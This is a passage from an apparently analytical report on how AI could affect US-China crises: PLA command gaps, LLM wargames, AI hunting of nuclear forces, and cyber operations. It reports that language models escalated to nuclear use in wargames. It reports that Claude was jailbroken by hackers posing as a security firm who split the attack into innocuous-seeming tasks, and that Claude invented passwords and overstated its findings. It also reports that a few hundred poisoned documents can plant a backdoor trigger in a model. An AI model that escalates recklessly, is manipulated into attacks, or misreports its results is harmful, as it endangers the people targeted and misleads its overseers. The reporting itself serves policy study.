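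The shortage of experienced commanders became much worse in 2026. On 24 January China's defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, a vice-chairman of the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, and Liu Zhenli, the chief of its joint staff. According to *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* (Lim, 2026), they were the last two men at the top of the PLA with substantial operational experience. The Communist Party expelled both on 21 September (Xinhua, *Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli expelled from CPC, military for serious discipline*, 2026).

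China's Central Military Commission had seven members in 2022 and now has two: Xi Jinping and Zhang Shengmin. Zhang made his career investigating officers and has never commanded troops in the field. In late October the party promoted him to the Politburo, according to ABC News' *China elevates a military general to Politburo, seeks to strengthen party discipline* (2026). It named nobody to the commission's empty seats, according to ABC Color's *China eleva al Politburó al único militar que permanece junto a Xi* (2026). CNA's *What China's new PLA leaders reveal about Xi's unfinished military rebuild* (2026) reported in August that newly promoted generals had taken over some key commands, while acting or unconfirmed officers appeared to hold many other senior posts.

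These gaps could make China more cautious, because Xi may not want to test new commanders against the United States. They could also make it less cautious, if nobody left at the top has the experience and standing to tell him that a plan will fail. Lim cites the China specialist Joel Wuthnow, who thinks the greater danger will come in the late 2020s, when better-qualified commanders have taken over but are less able to challenge Xi's optimism about war.

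### What PLA Daily has published about who decides

Lim, a political scientist, tested whether the PLA publicly accepts the idea that AI could make up for weak commanders. Lim searched more than 145,000 *PLA Daily* articles from January 2018 to June 2026 and used Chinese keywords to identify about 57,000 that dealt with AI, command or party control. The number of articles that explicitly assigned the final decision, or responsibility for it, to a human commander rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025.

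That 3.4-fold increase mostly reflects a rough tripling in the number of articles linking AI to command over the same period. A typical article on the subject was only slightly more likely to assert human authority in 2025 than in 2018. The stronger finding is that writers in *PLA Daily* kept describing AI as an assistant that sorts information and drafts options, even as enthusiasm for AI grew. Lim found almost no support for letting it replace commanders' judgement.

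They usually defended this position on military grounds, arguing that a machine cannot bear responsibility for a war. Military arguments outnumbered appeals to party control by well over 20 to one. The Central Military Commission controls the newspaper, so the articles show what the PLA has been willing to endorse in public, which may differ from what officers believe or what Xi intends. A keyword search can also misclassify what an article argues. Still, if Xi wants AI to compensate for commanders he distrusts, he is contradicting the position his military's newspaper has published for eight years.

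Lim also found about 340 articles that discussed AI together with data quality. The newspaper has paid more attention to falsified reports, mentioning "data fabrication" 24 times in the first half of 2026, compared with six times in all of 2025. But no article warned that officers frightened by the purges might send up false reports, which would then go into the PLA's AI systems. Chinese officers may see this danger but be unable to write about it, because the warning would amount to criticism of Xi.

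The Soviet Union had a similar problem in the early 1980s. The KGB, its main intelligence agency, told its officers abroad to look for signs that the West was preparing a surprise nuclear attack. According to the defector Oleg Gordievsky, some officers sent alarming reports they did not believe, because Moscow had asked for them. Software trained on such reports would have reproduced Moscow's fears as if they were evidence.

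The problem affects some military uses of AI more than others. As Lim points out, a program that recognises submarines from sonar recordings does not rely on officers' reports of how ready their units are. A program that advises Xi on whether a landing would succeed would probably rely on them, and if it overstated the readiness of Chinese forces, it could make a dispute more likely to start.

### Whether Beijing will let junior commanders decide

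A ship's captain may get good advice from AI but lack the authority to act on it. Beauchamp-Mustafaga, Ke and colleagues (2026), in *How Chinese Military Decisions About Adopting Mission Command Could Affect a Future*, examine whether the PLA will adopt mission command, in which senior officers set goals and their subordinates decide how to meet them. Some PLA researchers favour it because they expect future battles to produce too much information for a few people at the top to handle, but the Communist Party's wish for political control weighs against adopting it.

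Beauchamp-Mustafaga and colleagues, who work at RAND, describe three possible futures.

| Future | How the PLA would decide | Likely effect in a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Full mission command | Faster and more adaptable decisions | Leaders may be more willing to use force |
| Partial mission command | Practice varies from unit to unit | Some units exceed their authority, so more crises start unexpectedly |
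| Continued central control | Slower and less flexible decisions | Much as now, or with worse PLA performance |

They expect adoption to be uneven and incomplete, which is closest to the second future, the one in which disputes are most likely to start. American forces might meet a cautious captain one week and an aggressive one the next, with no way to tell which was following orders. Strictly, an act that exceeded a captain's orders would not count as a militarised dispute, but Washington could easily respond as if Beijing had ordered it.

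*The Transformation of the Chinese People's Liberation Army into a 'World-class Military'*, a paper from the German think tank SWP, notes that PLA doctrine prescribes mission command, in which subordinates decide how to carry out their orders, while Xi has concentrated decision-making in his own hands. AI could help him centralise it further, because better communications and automatic summaries would let a headquarters follow a single ship and send it orders directly. That would reduce the risk from rogue captains. But if several incidents happened at once, the captains involved might all have to wait for the same few people to answer.

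### Language models in wargames

In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had language models run eight imaginary countries for 14 simulated days. Each country could choose from 27 actions, ranging from negotiation to a nuclear attack. Each simulation began with a neutral situation, an invasion or a cyberattack. All five models tested escalated at times, in patterns that were hard to predict, and in rare cases models used nuclear weapons. The models also tended to start arms races.

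In another 2024 study, Max Lamparth and colleagues had 214 national security experts play a fictional crisis between the United States and China, and asked language models to simulate the same teams. People and models made broadly similar choices, but the models could be more aggressive, and changes to the scenario significantly affected the models' choices. The simulated team discussions were implausibly harmonious. Telling a model that all its players were pacifists, or that all were aggressive sociopaths, made no significant difference to its choices.

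In February 2026 Kenneth Payne of King's College London published a study in which three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. On each turn a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. In 95 per cent of the 21 games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield. All-out nuclear attack was rare. No model chose to give in, although they sometimes reduced the level of violence. Threats led opponents to escalate more often than to comply. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in open-ended games but escalated sharply when it faced a deadline.

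Other research suggests that users can change this behaviour. Sebastian Elbaum and Jonathan Panter reported in 2025 that two simple, non-technical interventions substantially reduced escalation in a wargame taken from an earlier study. They concluded that calls to keep language models out of national security work were premature. Their result means that a commander who wanted aggressive advice could probably get it by changing the instructions.

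The advice also depends on which model is used. In 2025, a team at CSIS gave seven models 400 foreign policy scenarios. The three that gave the most escalatory advice were Qwen2, from the Chinese company Alibaba, and two American models, one from Meta and one from Google. All seven showed some bias between countries, often recommending less forceful action for China and Russia than for the United States and Britain. A PLA planner who asked such a model what the United States would do might therefore get an answer that was too warlike.

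These experiments are weak evidence about what governments would do. Using a nuclear weapon in a game has no real consequences, and a model may respond as if it were writing fiction. The models were trained on novels and strategy books, in which crises usually get worse because that makes them more interesting to read about. Real leaders have advisers, allies and families, and many leaders have backed down. The 21 games also provide much less evidence than 21 independent crises would, because they involved only three models and each model tends to make similar choices every time. No government is known to have let a language model make the decisions that models made in Payne's games.

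The experiments are better evidence about the advice an officer might receive. If a model tends to leave out the option of giving way, a tired staff officer may not think to add it. That would affect whether a dispute escalates more than whether it starts, because officers are most likely to rely on a model's list of options when they have little time. However, a chatbot can cause trouble without favouring escalation, as in the ship case, where it got a fact wrong and people did the planning that followed.

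### Misreading an American signal

Much of the data the PLA's event-prediction software would use is public. In 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some from the PLA's Academy of Military Science, had adapted an open model from Meta for gathering intelligence and answering military questions. OECD's *Chinese AI Firms Expose U.S. Military Movements During Iran Conflict* (2026) describes private Chinese companies that used AI on satellite images and other open sources to reveal where American troops and equipment were going.

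Finding a ship is easier than understanding why it is there. During the Taiwan crisis of March 1996, a program that counted American warships and measured their distance from the island would have recorded a large build-up. It might have missed the decision to keep the carriers out of the Taiwan Strait, because it would have tracked only where the ships went. A program might also have missed Washington's decision to postpone a missile test in August 2022. Postponing a test leaves little data, although it may be the clearest sign that a government wants to calm things down.

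American officials also speak to several audiences at once. A senator's call to defend Taiwan may be aimed at voters, while a bland State Department sentence may have taken a week to negotiate. An experienced diplomat can tell which statements to take seriously. An AI model may be able to do the same if its training data contain enough similar cases, but the United States and China have had few serious crises.

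Warnings of attack are also hard to interpret because attacks are rare. Suppose a program checks every week for signs that the United States is about to attack, and that real preparations occur in one week out of 1,000. The program detects 95 per cent of real preparations and gives a false alarm in 2 per cent of ordinary weeks. Over 1,000 weeks it would produce about 20 false alarms and one real one, so any given alarm would have a less than 5 per cent chance of being real. An officer who had heard only that the program catches 95 per cent of attacks would take the alarm far too seriously.

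A second program with the same error rates would help a great deal if its mistakes were independent of the first one's. If both then raised the alarm in the same week, the chance of a real attack would rise to about 69 per cent. But the second alarm would add no evidence if both programs were relying on the same false article.

Anyone who knows what a program reads can try to plant such an article. Researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute showed in October 2025 that about 250 malicious documents in a language model's training data could create a hidden trigger, even in a model with 13 billion parameters. Their trigger only made the model produce gibberish, and making one that subtly changed a military assessment would presumably be harder. Falsifying what the program reads after training is often simpler. In June 2021 false position signals showed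 a British and a Dutch warship approaching the Russian naval base at Sevastopol in Crimea, while a webcam showed both tied up in Odesa. The ship-tracking software that PLA units want would rely on the same kind of signal.

The United States has reasons to deceive China's intelligence and decision-support AI in a war, for instance to hide its ships. A third party that wanted a confrontation might deceive these systems in peacetime. American deception could weaken deterrence, which depends on Chinese leaders reading American warnings correctly. If they learned that someone had been feeding their software false data, they might distrust a true signal that American forces were standing down.

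### Catching mistakes and buying time

People made this kind of error long before chatbots existed, as American intelligence officers did with the *Yinhe*. In July 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser in the Persian Gulf, shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. The ship's computers had correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing, but sailors under stress reported that it was descending towards them. The captain would have saved lives if he had relied more on the computers.

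In a more recent example, from the war on Iran, an American missile strike hit a school in late February 2026 and killed an estimated 120 children. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* relays a Los Angeles Times report that investigators found two central failures: an intelligence analyst's note that others had missed, and computer systems that did not exchange data. Software that compared every target with every note on file might have caught the mistake. However, the three senators who wrote to Hegseth cited reports that an AI targeting platform had used outdated geographical data in the strike, so AI may also have repeated an old error.

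AI could also have helped to check the report on the Chinese ship. A separate program could compare each claim in a draft with the original manifest and flag any that the manifest did not support. It would need the original documents, because with only the finished report it would have little to check the claims against. In Global Times' *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation*, Tian Feng, a former research director at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, recommends checking information against several sources.

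Faster analysis can also give leaders more time. Suppose a suspicious ship will reach port in six hours and analysts need four hours to analyse the intelligence. That leaves two hours to question the findings, call Beijing and consider other options. If AI cuts the analysis to ten minutes, almost six hours remain. The benefit disappears if commanders use the saved time to send the boarding party sooner. In a crisis at sea they can often wait, because a cargo ship moves slowly and a navy can follow it for days, as the Americans did in 1993. Leaders would have far less time to wait if missiles were already in the air.

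Xi might gain more than an American president would from software that checks officers' reports directly against satellite images, fuel deliveries and maintenance sensors. If his officers are afraid to report bad news, the software could show him that a unit was not ready, and so discourage him from starting a confrontation. He would still depend on officers to tell him when the software was wrong.

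## Nuclear forces that AI might help to find

Software that can track ships and compare satellite images could also help to find nuclear missiles. China's nuclear deterrent depends on its second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after an attack. If Chinese leaders believed that American AI could find most of their missiles, they might act differently in a dispute, even if they were wrong.

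### China's arsenal in 2026

*Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* estimates that China has about 620 nuclear warheads (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026). The United States has about 3,700 and has deployed roughly 1,800 of them, according to Clubic's *La dissuasion nucléaire chinoise face à l'IA américaine*. China probably stores nearly all its warheads separately from its missiles. In notes to the 620 estimate, Kristensen (2026) suggests that about 34 may have been on missiles in January, but calls this very uncertain.

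The Pentagon expects China to have more than 1,000 nuclear warheads by 2030, according to *The Pentagon's (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report* (Korda 2026). American forecasts have been badly wrong before. In 1984 the Defense Intelligence Agency thought China might have more than 800 warheads by 1994, yet in 2020 the Pentagon put the number in the low 200s. The current forecast is more believable because China has tripled its arsenal since 2020.

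Since 2020 China has been building about 350 new missile silos, 320 of them in three desert fields in the north. The Pentagon says more than 100 of the desert silos probably hold missiles. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) says "hundreds", according to Defence Industry Europe's *SIPRI says nuclear-armed states are expanding and modernising arsenals*. Kristensen and Korda's team found no sign of widespread loading in commercial satellite images. SIPRI also estimates that China has about 620 warheads in total, but Kristensen and Korda have long helped to prepare its figures, so this is hardly independent confirmation.

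### Five steps to destroy a mobile missile

China also has more than 100 truck-mounted launchers for missiles that can reach the continental United States. An attacker has to complete five steps to destroy a launcher.

| Step | How AI could help | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Search images and radio signals for large vehicles | Tunnels, camouflage |
| Identify | Tell launchers from similar trucks | Decoys |
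| Track | Link sightings of the same vehicle | Movement between satellite passes |
| Strike | Match a weapon to the target and predict its route | Movement while the weapon is in flight |
| Confirm | Compare images from before and after | Smoke, wrecked decoys |

In the 1991 Gulf War, American and allied aircraft flew more than 2,400 missions against Iraq's mobile Scud missiles. Iraq still fired 88, and the hunt had minimal success, according to the Atlantic Council's *Left of Launch* (2017).

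Satellites have improved a great deal since then. *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* (Fetter and Sankaran, 2024) describes a commercial group of 21 satellites that can photograph the same place six times a day on average, with plans for up to 30 times a day. A launcher moving at 40 kilometres an hour could travel 160 kilometres between passes at the first rate, but only 32 at the second. Radar satellites can also see through cloud and darkness, which ordinary cameras can't. *AI and ISR*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites researchers who think a moderately large group of radar satellites could watch most of the likely deployment areas almost continuously. AI matters here because people could not examine that many images in time.

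A moving launcher also attracts attention. It travels in a convoy because it needs guards and because most countries keep the warhead crew separate from the launch crew, and the members of the convoy have to talk to each other. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Nuclear Stability and the Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2016) points out that an enemy can monitor those conversations and follow the vehicles.

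As with warnings of attack, even very good software would raise many false alarms. Suppose 100 launchers are driving among 9,900 similar trucks, and a program classifies 99 per cent of each correctly. It will flag 99 launchers and 99 trucks. The attacker could strike all 198, but would use half its weapons on trucks. China could also build decoys to increase the number of false targets.

The errors also build up from step to step. If the attacker succeeds 90 per cent of the time at each of the first four steps, its chance of destroying a given launcher is 0.9⁴, or 66 per cent, and about 34 of the 100 survive. At 99 per cent per step, about four survive, enough to destroy four American cities. To have an even chance of destroying all 100, the attacker would need to succeed 99.8 per cent of the time at every step. These figures assume that failures are independent. In practice, one effective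 decoy could defeat many attempts at once, so the attacker could never be sure of its success rate.

AI does little to help an attack on silos, because their locations are already visible, but silos are hard to destroy. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* explains that destroying one takes almost a direct hit, ideally with a nuclear weapon. Aiming two warheads at each of China's 350 new silos would use 700 warheads, nearly 40 per cent of those the United States has deployed. AI might help to identify empty silos, which would reduce the number of warheads needed.

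AI can also help the defender to hide, as RAND argued. A research proposal published by the Stanton Foundation (2021) describes a force that moves its launchers only during gaps in the attacker's surveillance, so that the attacker grows less certain where they are. Kristensen and colleagues think no attacker could stop China, with launchers in tunnels across vast mountain areas, from retaliating with at least some missiles.

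### Submarines, in both directions

China has six missile submarines with 12 missiles each. Satellite images from 8 March 2026 showed all six in port, four at their base on Hainan and two at a shipyard, so finding them that day did not require AI.

China's missile submarines are harder to find at sea than in port, though not as hard to find as American ones. Kristensen and colleagues cite an estimate that the first boats of China's current class were about 100 times as loud as the quietest American or Russian missile submarines. Newer ones are probably quieter. In a war, China would probably keep its submarines in defended waters in the South China Sea or the Bohai, a gulf near Beijing. Their missiles cannot reach the continental United States from the South China Sea.

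Hunting a submarine involves much the same steps as hunting a truck, but relies mostly on sound. AI can separate the faint sound of an engine from the noise of waves, shrimp and merchant ships, and combine readings from many sensors. Submarines are still hard to find, because one moving at 5 knots could be anywhere in an area of about 45,000 square nautical miles a day after its pursuer lost contact.

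The PLA wants to hunt American submarines the same way. Probasco and colleagues found that, besides the sonar software described earlier, it had requested a global system to analyse the underwater environment using satellite measurements of the sea surface's height and temperature. The system would first have to learn what the ocean normally looks like, so the PLA also asked for extra data storage and computing power.

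American attack submarines, which hunt ships and other submarines, would have to come fairly close to China in a war over Taiwan. Nuclear-armed missile submarines could stay farther away, because their missiles can fly more than 7,000 kilometres. Chinese AI is therefore much more likely to threaten the attack submarines, which matter for a conventional war, than America's nuclear deterrent. Washington might still worry about its deterrent if it saw Chinese sensors spreading across the Pacific.

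In *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence*, an interview recorded in November 2025, the two scholars argue that AI probably won't give any country a reliable way to disarm another. They still worry that AI could lead to arms races, riskier nuclear postures and very short response times.

### What Chinese researchers fear

On 23 November 2026 the New York Times published a review of more than 100 recent Chinese studies by military and civilian researchers. Its China correspondent, Chris Buckley, also interviewed experts and former American officials. The main fear was that AI would help American forces detect, track and strike Chinese missiles faster, according to *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* (Stanciuc, 2026). According to 聯合新聞網's *中國620枚核彈頭恐難保？*, Gerald Brown, a former State Department analyst, told the newspaper that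 China worries the United States could strike any weapon as soon as it left its hiding place or started to move.

Two researchers at the PLA's Academy of Military Science wrote that AI and other technologies could cut the time the United States needs for a nuclear decision from 15–30 minutes to 90 seconds or less. Their scenario was hypothetical, and a faster decision would not shorten the missiles' flight time. A mobile launcher travelling at 40 kilometres an hour covers about 13 kilometres during a 20-minute decision and one kilometre in 90 seconds. It could then drive another 20 kilometres during an intercontinental missile's half-hour flight. A quicker decision would help the attacker, but the launcher could still escape unless the attacker fired from much closer or could redirect the weapon in flight.

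La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : l'armée chinoise craint que l'IA des États-Unis ne détruise ses missiles* (2026) notes that the review does not show that AI can already locate Chinese missiles and contains no official statement from Beijing. Published studies also cannot establish what Xi thinks. Semafor's *China's nuclear thinking has shifted* cites Tong Zhao, a specialist on Chinese nuclear policy, who believes that many senior officials and experts in China do not know the government's nuclear strategy.

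The fear also predates the current AI boom. *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman 2026), a SIPRI study, describes a 2018 report from Tsinghua University in Beijing. The report argued that AI could upset the balance between major powers by making retaliation less credible, even if it remained possible. It suggested that a threatened country could attack the enemy's sensors, feed them false data or strengthen its own silos. But it also suggested that better reconnaissance might calm a crisis by giving leaders more reliable information about a rival they did not trust.

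Saalman points out that Chinese academics draw heavily on Western writing about American weapons. Some of their fear may therefore reflect American claims, often optimistic, about what AI will do.

### If China doubts its deterrent

A government that fears losing its missiles can build more of them. China's new silos fit that motive, but Kristensen and colleagues list many other likely reasons for them, including American missile defences and national prestige. Zhao thinks the build-up came largely from a belief that looking weak was encouraging the United States to be more assertive. AI may have added to China's reasons, but there is little evidence that it was the main one.

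China could also move to launch on warning, which means firing its missiles when it detects an incoming attack, before the enemy's warheads land. This especially suits missiles in silos, which cannot be hidden and would have to be launched to survive. The Pentagon thinks China is preparing to do this. According to Korda, Chinese satellites can reportedly detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch and alert a command centre within three or four minutes. China would then have about 25 minutes to decide whether to fire back at a missile launched from the United States, and perhaps 10 minutes for one launched from a submarine in the western Pacific.

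In a November 2021 exercise, a Chinese missile battalion learned that an enemy strike would "kill" it in five minutes. Its commander ordered a launch on the spot instead of an evacuation. Kristensen and colleagues do not think this proves a new policy. The battalion may have had only conventional missiles, and China may only want the option of firing quickly in a crisis.

Launch on warning makes a false alarm much more dangerous. According to Clubic, two PLA institutes warned in 2026 that AI could amplify false information up the chain of command. The order to fire would come from the Central Military Commission, which now has only two members. Horowitz (2026) argues that nuclear-armed states are less likely to use AI in dangerous ways if they are confident they can retaliate. If he is right, the countries most afraid that AI could help find their nuclear forces will also be the most tempted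 to rely on it for speed.

Storing warheads separately creates another problem in a crisis. To be ready to retaliate, China would have to take warheads out of storage, fit them to missiles and send launchers out of their tunnels. American satellites would probably detect at least some of this. Washington might mistake it for preparations for an attack, and the launchers would be easier to find on the road. Leaving the launchers in the tunnels would avoid both dangers, but Chinese leaders would do so only if they were confident that the tunnels would protect the launchers.

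Conventional fighting could cause the same fear. China has about 300 launchers for the DF-26 missile, which can carry a nuclear or conventional warhead and reach American bases on Guam. In a war over Taiwan, American forces would want to destroy those launchers to protect Guam, and the software that found them might not be able to tell which carried nuclear warheads. Chinese officials have privately said that they reserve the right to use nuclear weapons if conventional weapons hit their nuclear forces. SIPRI (2025) warns more generally that AI outside nuclear systems can raise the risk of nuclear escalation.

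### If China trusts its deterrent

One drawback of China feeling secure is that skirmishes could become more likely. In 1965 the political scientist Glenn Snyder described what is now known as the stability-instability paradox: the more stable the balance between two sides' nuclear forces, the less stable the peace between them at lower levels of violence. If each side is sure that a nuclear war would destroy it, neither expects the other to start one over a skirmish, so the threat of nuclear war does less to prevent skirmishes.

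The paradox requires both sides to feel secure. The United States already has a deterrent that China cannot destroy, so the paradox would apply if China became confident in its own. A more confident China might ram more ships or seize a reef, expecting the response to stay conventional.

The argument that a secure nuclear deterrent makes limited force safe is weaker if leaders think a small fight could get out of control. A captain who fires without orders, or a strike on a nuclear-armed DF-26 missile mistaken for a conventional one, could lead to a nuclear crisis that neither government wanted.

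Statistical evidence for the paradox is mixed. In 2009 Robert Rauchhaus found that two nuclear-armed states were far less likely to go to war with each other than two states without nuclear weapons, but more likely to have lower-level disputes, as the paradox predicts. In 2015 Mark Bell and Nicholas Miller re-examined the question with different methods and found that nuclear pairs did not differ significantly from other pairs in either wars or low-level conflict. They also pointed out that Rauchhaus's estimate implied nuclear pairs were about 2.7 million times less likely to fight a war, which is hard to believe when so few such pairs exist.

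Bell and Miller found more low-level conflict when only one state had nuclear weapons. They thought this was because states take on wider interests after acquiring the bomb. If so, the effect may matter more for China's disputes with the Philippines or Japan, which could then draw in the United States.

India and Pakistan are the usual example in favour of the paradox, because they fought in the Kargil district of Kashmir in 1999, a year after both tested nuclear weapons. Paul Kapur found that their disputes became more frequent as their nuclear programmes advanced, but his explanation was almost the opposite of the paradox. He argued that Pakistan took risks because the situation was unstable, and that it expected fear of nuclear war to restrain India and bring in outside mediators.

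China's own history also fits the theory poorly. In March 1969, when its arsenal was tiny and vulnerable, Chinese troops ambushed a Soviet patrol on a disputed river island. The Soviet Union hinted at a nuclear strike later that year, and Chinese leaders left Beijing in October because they feared one. China's insecure deterrent did not prevent the clash, but it made the aftermath far more frightening.

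This research compares states that have nuclear weapons with states that don't, but China has had them since 1964. AI might change how much Beijing trusts its weapons, which no dataset records. The evidence therefore does not justify a confident forecast that a more secure China would start more disputes, though it does not rule out that possibility.

### A patrol aircraft off Hainan

Suppose an American patrol aircraft is dropping sonar buoys over international waters south of Hainan while China holds large exercises around Taiwan. Two Chinese missile submarines have just left their base with an escort of warships. The American crew is looking for attack submarines that might threaten an aircraft carrier. Chinese commanders can see the aircraft and the buoys, but they don't know the crew's orders.

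In the first version, Chinese leaders trust their deterrent. They believe hundreds of missiles in silos and tunnels would survive an attack, so losing two submarines would not leave the country defenceless. They see the flight as another case of American spying, like the voyage of the USNS Impeccable in 2009. They may send a fighter to fly dangerously close, partly because they are confident the incident will stay small. If the aircraft collide, they can wait for the facts before responding.

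In the second version, the same leaders believe that American AI is already tracking most of their mobile launchers and that many of the new silos are still empty. To them, the submarines look like the part of the deterrent that has to survive, and the aircraft may be locating the submarines for an attack.

Some invented numbers show how much this changes. Suppose driving the aircraft away by force would do China 20 points of harm, because the United States would retaliate, but would certainly save the submarines if an attack was coming. If losing the submarines would do 50 points of harm, force makes sense only when the chance of an attack is above 40 per cent. If losing them would leave China open to nuclear blackmail and do 1,000 points of harm, the threshold falls to 2 per cent. An analyst who put the chance at 5 per cent would advise restraint in the first case and force in the second.

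The flight itself is not a militarised dispute, but China could turn it into one. A secure China might harass the aircraft, which would be a level 3 dispute. An insecure China might shoot it down, at level 4, and also order launchers out of their tunnels and warheads out of storage. American software would flag the convoys, and American commanders would probably send more aircraft to investigate. Recalling the first aircraft might calm Beijing, but Washington would then know less about where the submarines were when it most wanted that information.

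## Cyber operations and attacks on AI programmes

Most cyber operations do not count as militarised disputes, even when one state's armed forces carry them out against another. The Correlates of War project counts only explicit and overt threats, displays or uses of military force, and hackers usually hide who they are and whom they work for. Most cyber operations also steal or delete data without causing physical damage. The project's list of hostile actions does not include cyberattacks, so researchers classifying disputes would have to judge each case against the definition.

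The clearest case would be a cyberattack that caused physical destruction and that a government admitted. If the PLA hacked an American dam, opened its gates to flood a town and announced that this was a response to arms sales to Taiwan, coders would presumably record an attack, at level 4. A public threat to do so would be level 2. If Beijing denied involvement, the case would be much harder to classify, even with the same death toll. If the United States then replied with an air strike, it would probably be coded as the initiator of the dispute.

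AI could therefore multiply hostile acts between the two countries without increasing the number of recorded disputes. It would affect that number if governments began to respond to hacking with force or to see a rival's AI programme as worth attacking.

### Chinese operations on the public record

In February 2024 American security agencies warned that Chinese state hackers, whom Microsoft had named Volt Typhoon, had broken into communications, energy, transport and water systems in the United States. The hackers had kept access to some of these networks for at least five years. They used stolen passwords and tools that administrators already used, so they set off few alarms. The agencies concluded that the hackers were preparing to disrupt services in a crisis or war, because targets such as water utilities hold few secrets.

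Such preparation is known as pre-positioning. It serves a similar purpose to a military deployment, but these intrusions weren't a display of force because the hackers were trying to stay hidden. The *Wall Street Journal* later reported that, at a meeting in Geneva in December 2024, Chinese officials had hinted that the intrusions were connected with American support for Taiwan. The Americans present took this as a warning, although the remark was indirect and made in private, which leaves it well short of an explicit threat.

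Volt Typhoon began years before chatbots were very useful to hackers. In early 2024 OpenAI and Microsoft reported that Chinese groups were using language models for small jobs, such as translating documents and finding errors in code, but by the autumn of 2025 at least one group was using them for far more.

In November 2025 Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, reported that hackers it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its coding software to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The hackers told Claude that it was working for a legitimate security firm, and split the attack into tasks that each looked harmless on their own. Claude looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per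 cent of the work. People stepped in at four to six points in each campaign, for example to approve the move from scanning a network to breaking into it.

The hackers got into only a few of the organisations. Claude sometimes invented passwords, or presented public information as a secret it had discovered, so people had to check its results. Some security researchers complained that Anthropic had published too little technical evidence for others to test its account.

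Anthropic noticed the campaign because the hackers were using its service. If a group ran an open Chinese model on its own computers, no AI company would have a record of that use, and on cyber tasks those models are only months behind American ones. The information made public since November 2025 therefore probably understates how much Chinese hackers use AI. The same is probably true of American hackers, about whom even less is public. In October 2025 China accused the US National Security Agency of breaking into the centre that keeps China's standard time.

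### Why hacking has rarely led to fighting

The political scientists Brandon Valeriano and Ryan Maness looked for cyber conflict between 126 pairs of rival states from 2001 to 2011. They found it in only 20 pairs, and counted 110 incidents, which they grouped into 45 cyber disputes. Most of the incidents did limited damage, and Valeriano and Maness concluded that states were holding back.

States may overlook some cyberattacks because they do little harm, but the type of attack also seems to matter. In survey experiments that Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider published in 2019, Americans were less willing to escalate after a cyberattack than after a conventional or nuclear attack that did the same damage. Schneider had earlier found similar restraint among players in crisis wargames at the US Naval War College.

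Washington's response to Chinese hacking fits this pattern. The FBI responded to the hacking group Volt Typhoon by obtaining a court order to remove malicious software from hundreds of routers. The Treasury imposed sanctions after another group, Salt Typhoon, broke into American telephone companies and the systems they use for police wiretaps. None of the likely disputes listed earlier began with a cyberattack.

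Hacking may take the place of force. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone, and President Trump called off air strikes that would have killed people. American forces instead reportedly disabled a database that Iran used to plan attacks on shipping.

This evidence has a large gap because no state has yet killed many people by hacking another. The surveys can describe such an attack but can't reproduce the pressure on a president who has to respond to one. Kreps and Schneider also didn't survey Chinese officials or citizens.

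### What more autonomy could change

The number of operations may matter more than their speed. Suppose each intrusion into a power or water system has a one-in-1,000 chance of killing people, whether or not the hackers intend it. With 100 intrusions a year, the chance of at least one fatal incident is just under 10 per cent. If AI agents let the same number of hackers carry out 1,000 intrusions, the chance rises to 63 per cent.

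The hackers in the 2025 campaign made a few important decisions themselves, and a cautious officer could have stopped the operation at those points. Software hidden in a closed network may have no way to get human approval before it acts. If it were instructed to act once a war began and treated an ordinary loss of contact as the start of one, it could cut off a city's power in peacetime. A model that invents passwords might also make that kind of mistake. But a government that wanted reliable access in wartime would have good reason to limit the software's freedom, because one premature attack could expose the whole operation.

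Faster cyberattacks do not necessarily force leaders to decide faster. A country that finds spies in its telephone system can take a month to respond and lose little. The United States would have much less time if the power failed at its bases on Guam while Chinese ships were gathering near Taiwan. American commanders would have to consider whether an invasion was about to begin, and they might send out ships and aircraft before anyone knew why the power had failed. Cyber operations are therefore more likely to worsen a dispute over Taiwan than to start one on their own.

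### Mutual assured AI malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that great powers would act to stop a rival from building superintelligence. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. The paper reasons that other states would fear domination if the rival kept control of the superintelligence, and that everyone would be in danger if the rival lost control. Other states would therefore have a reason to disable the project either way, and a rival that knew this should be deterred from racing for a monopoly. The paper calls this form of deterrence mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

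In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney separates the forecast that states will threaten to sabotage rivals' AI programmes from the recommendation that they should. Both depend on each side being able to see how far its rival has progressed, sabotage doing real damage, the rival believing the threat, and retaliation staying limited.

### Seeing how far a rival has got

The largest AI projects are hard to hide because they need chips worth billions of dollars, housed in data centres that give off a great deal of heat. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, add that security at most AI companies is lax, so a determined intelligence service can find out what they are doing. Intelligence services already spy on rivals' technology, so they would need no special theory of superintelligence to start spying on AI projects.

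Critics doubt that this is enough. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, published by AI Frontiers, Jason Ross Arnold worries that a sudden advance could take a rival by surprise. Satellites can photograph a data centre but not an improvement in training methods. DeepSeek's R1 surprised many Americans in January 2025 even though the company had been publishing its research.

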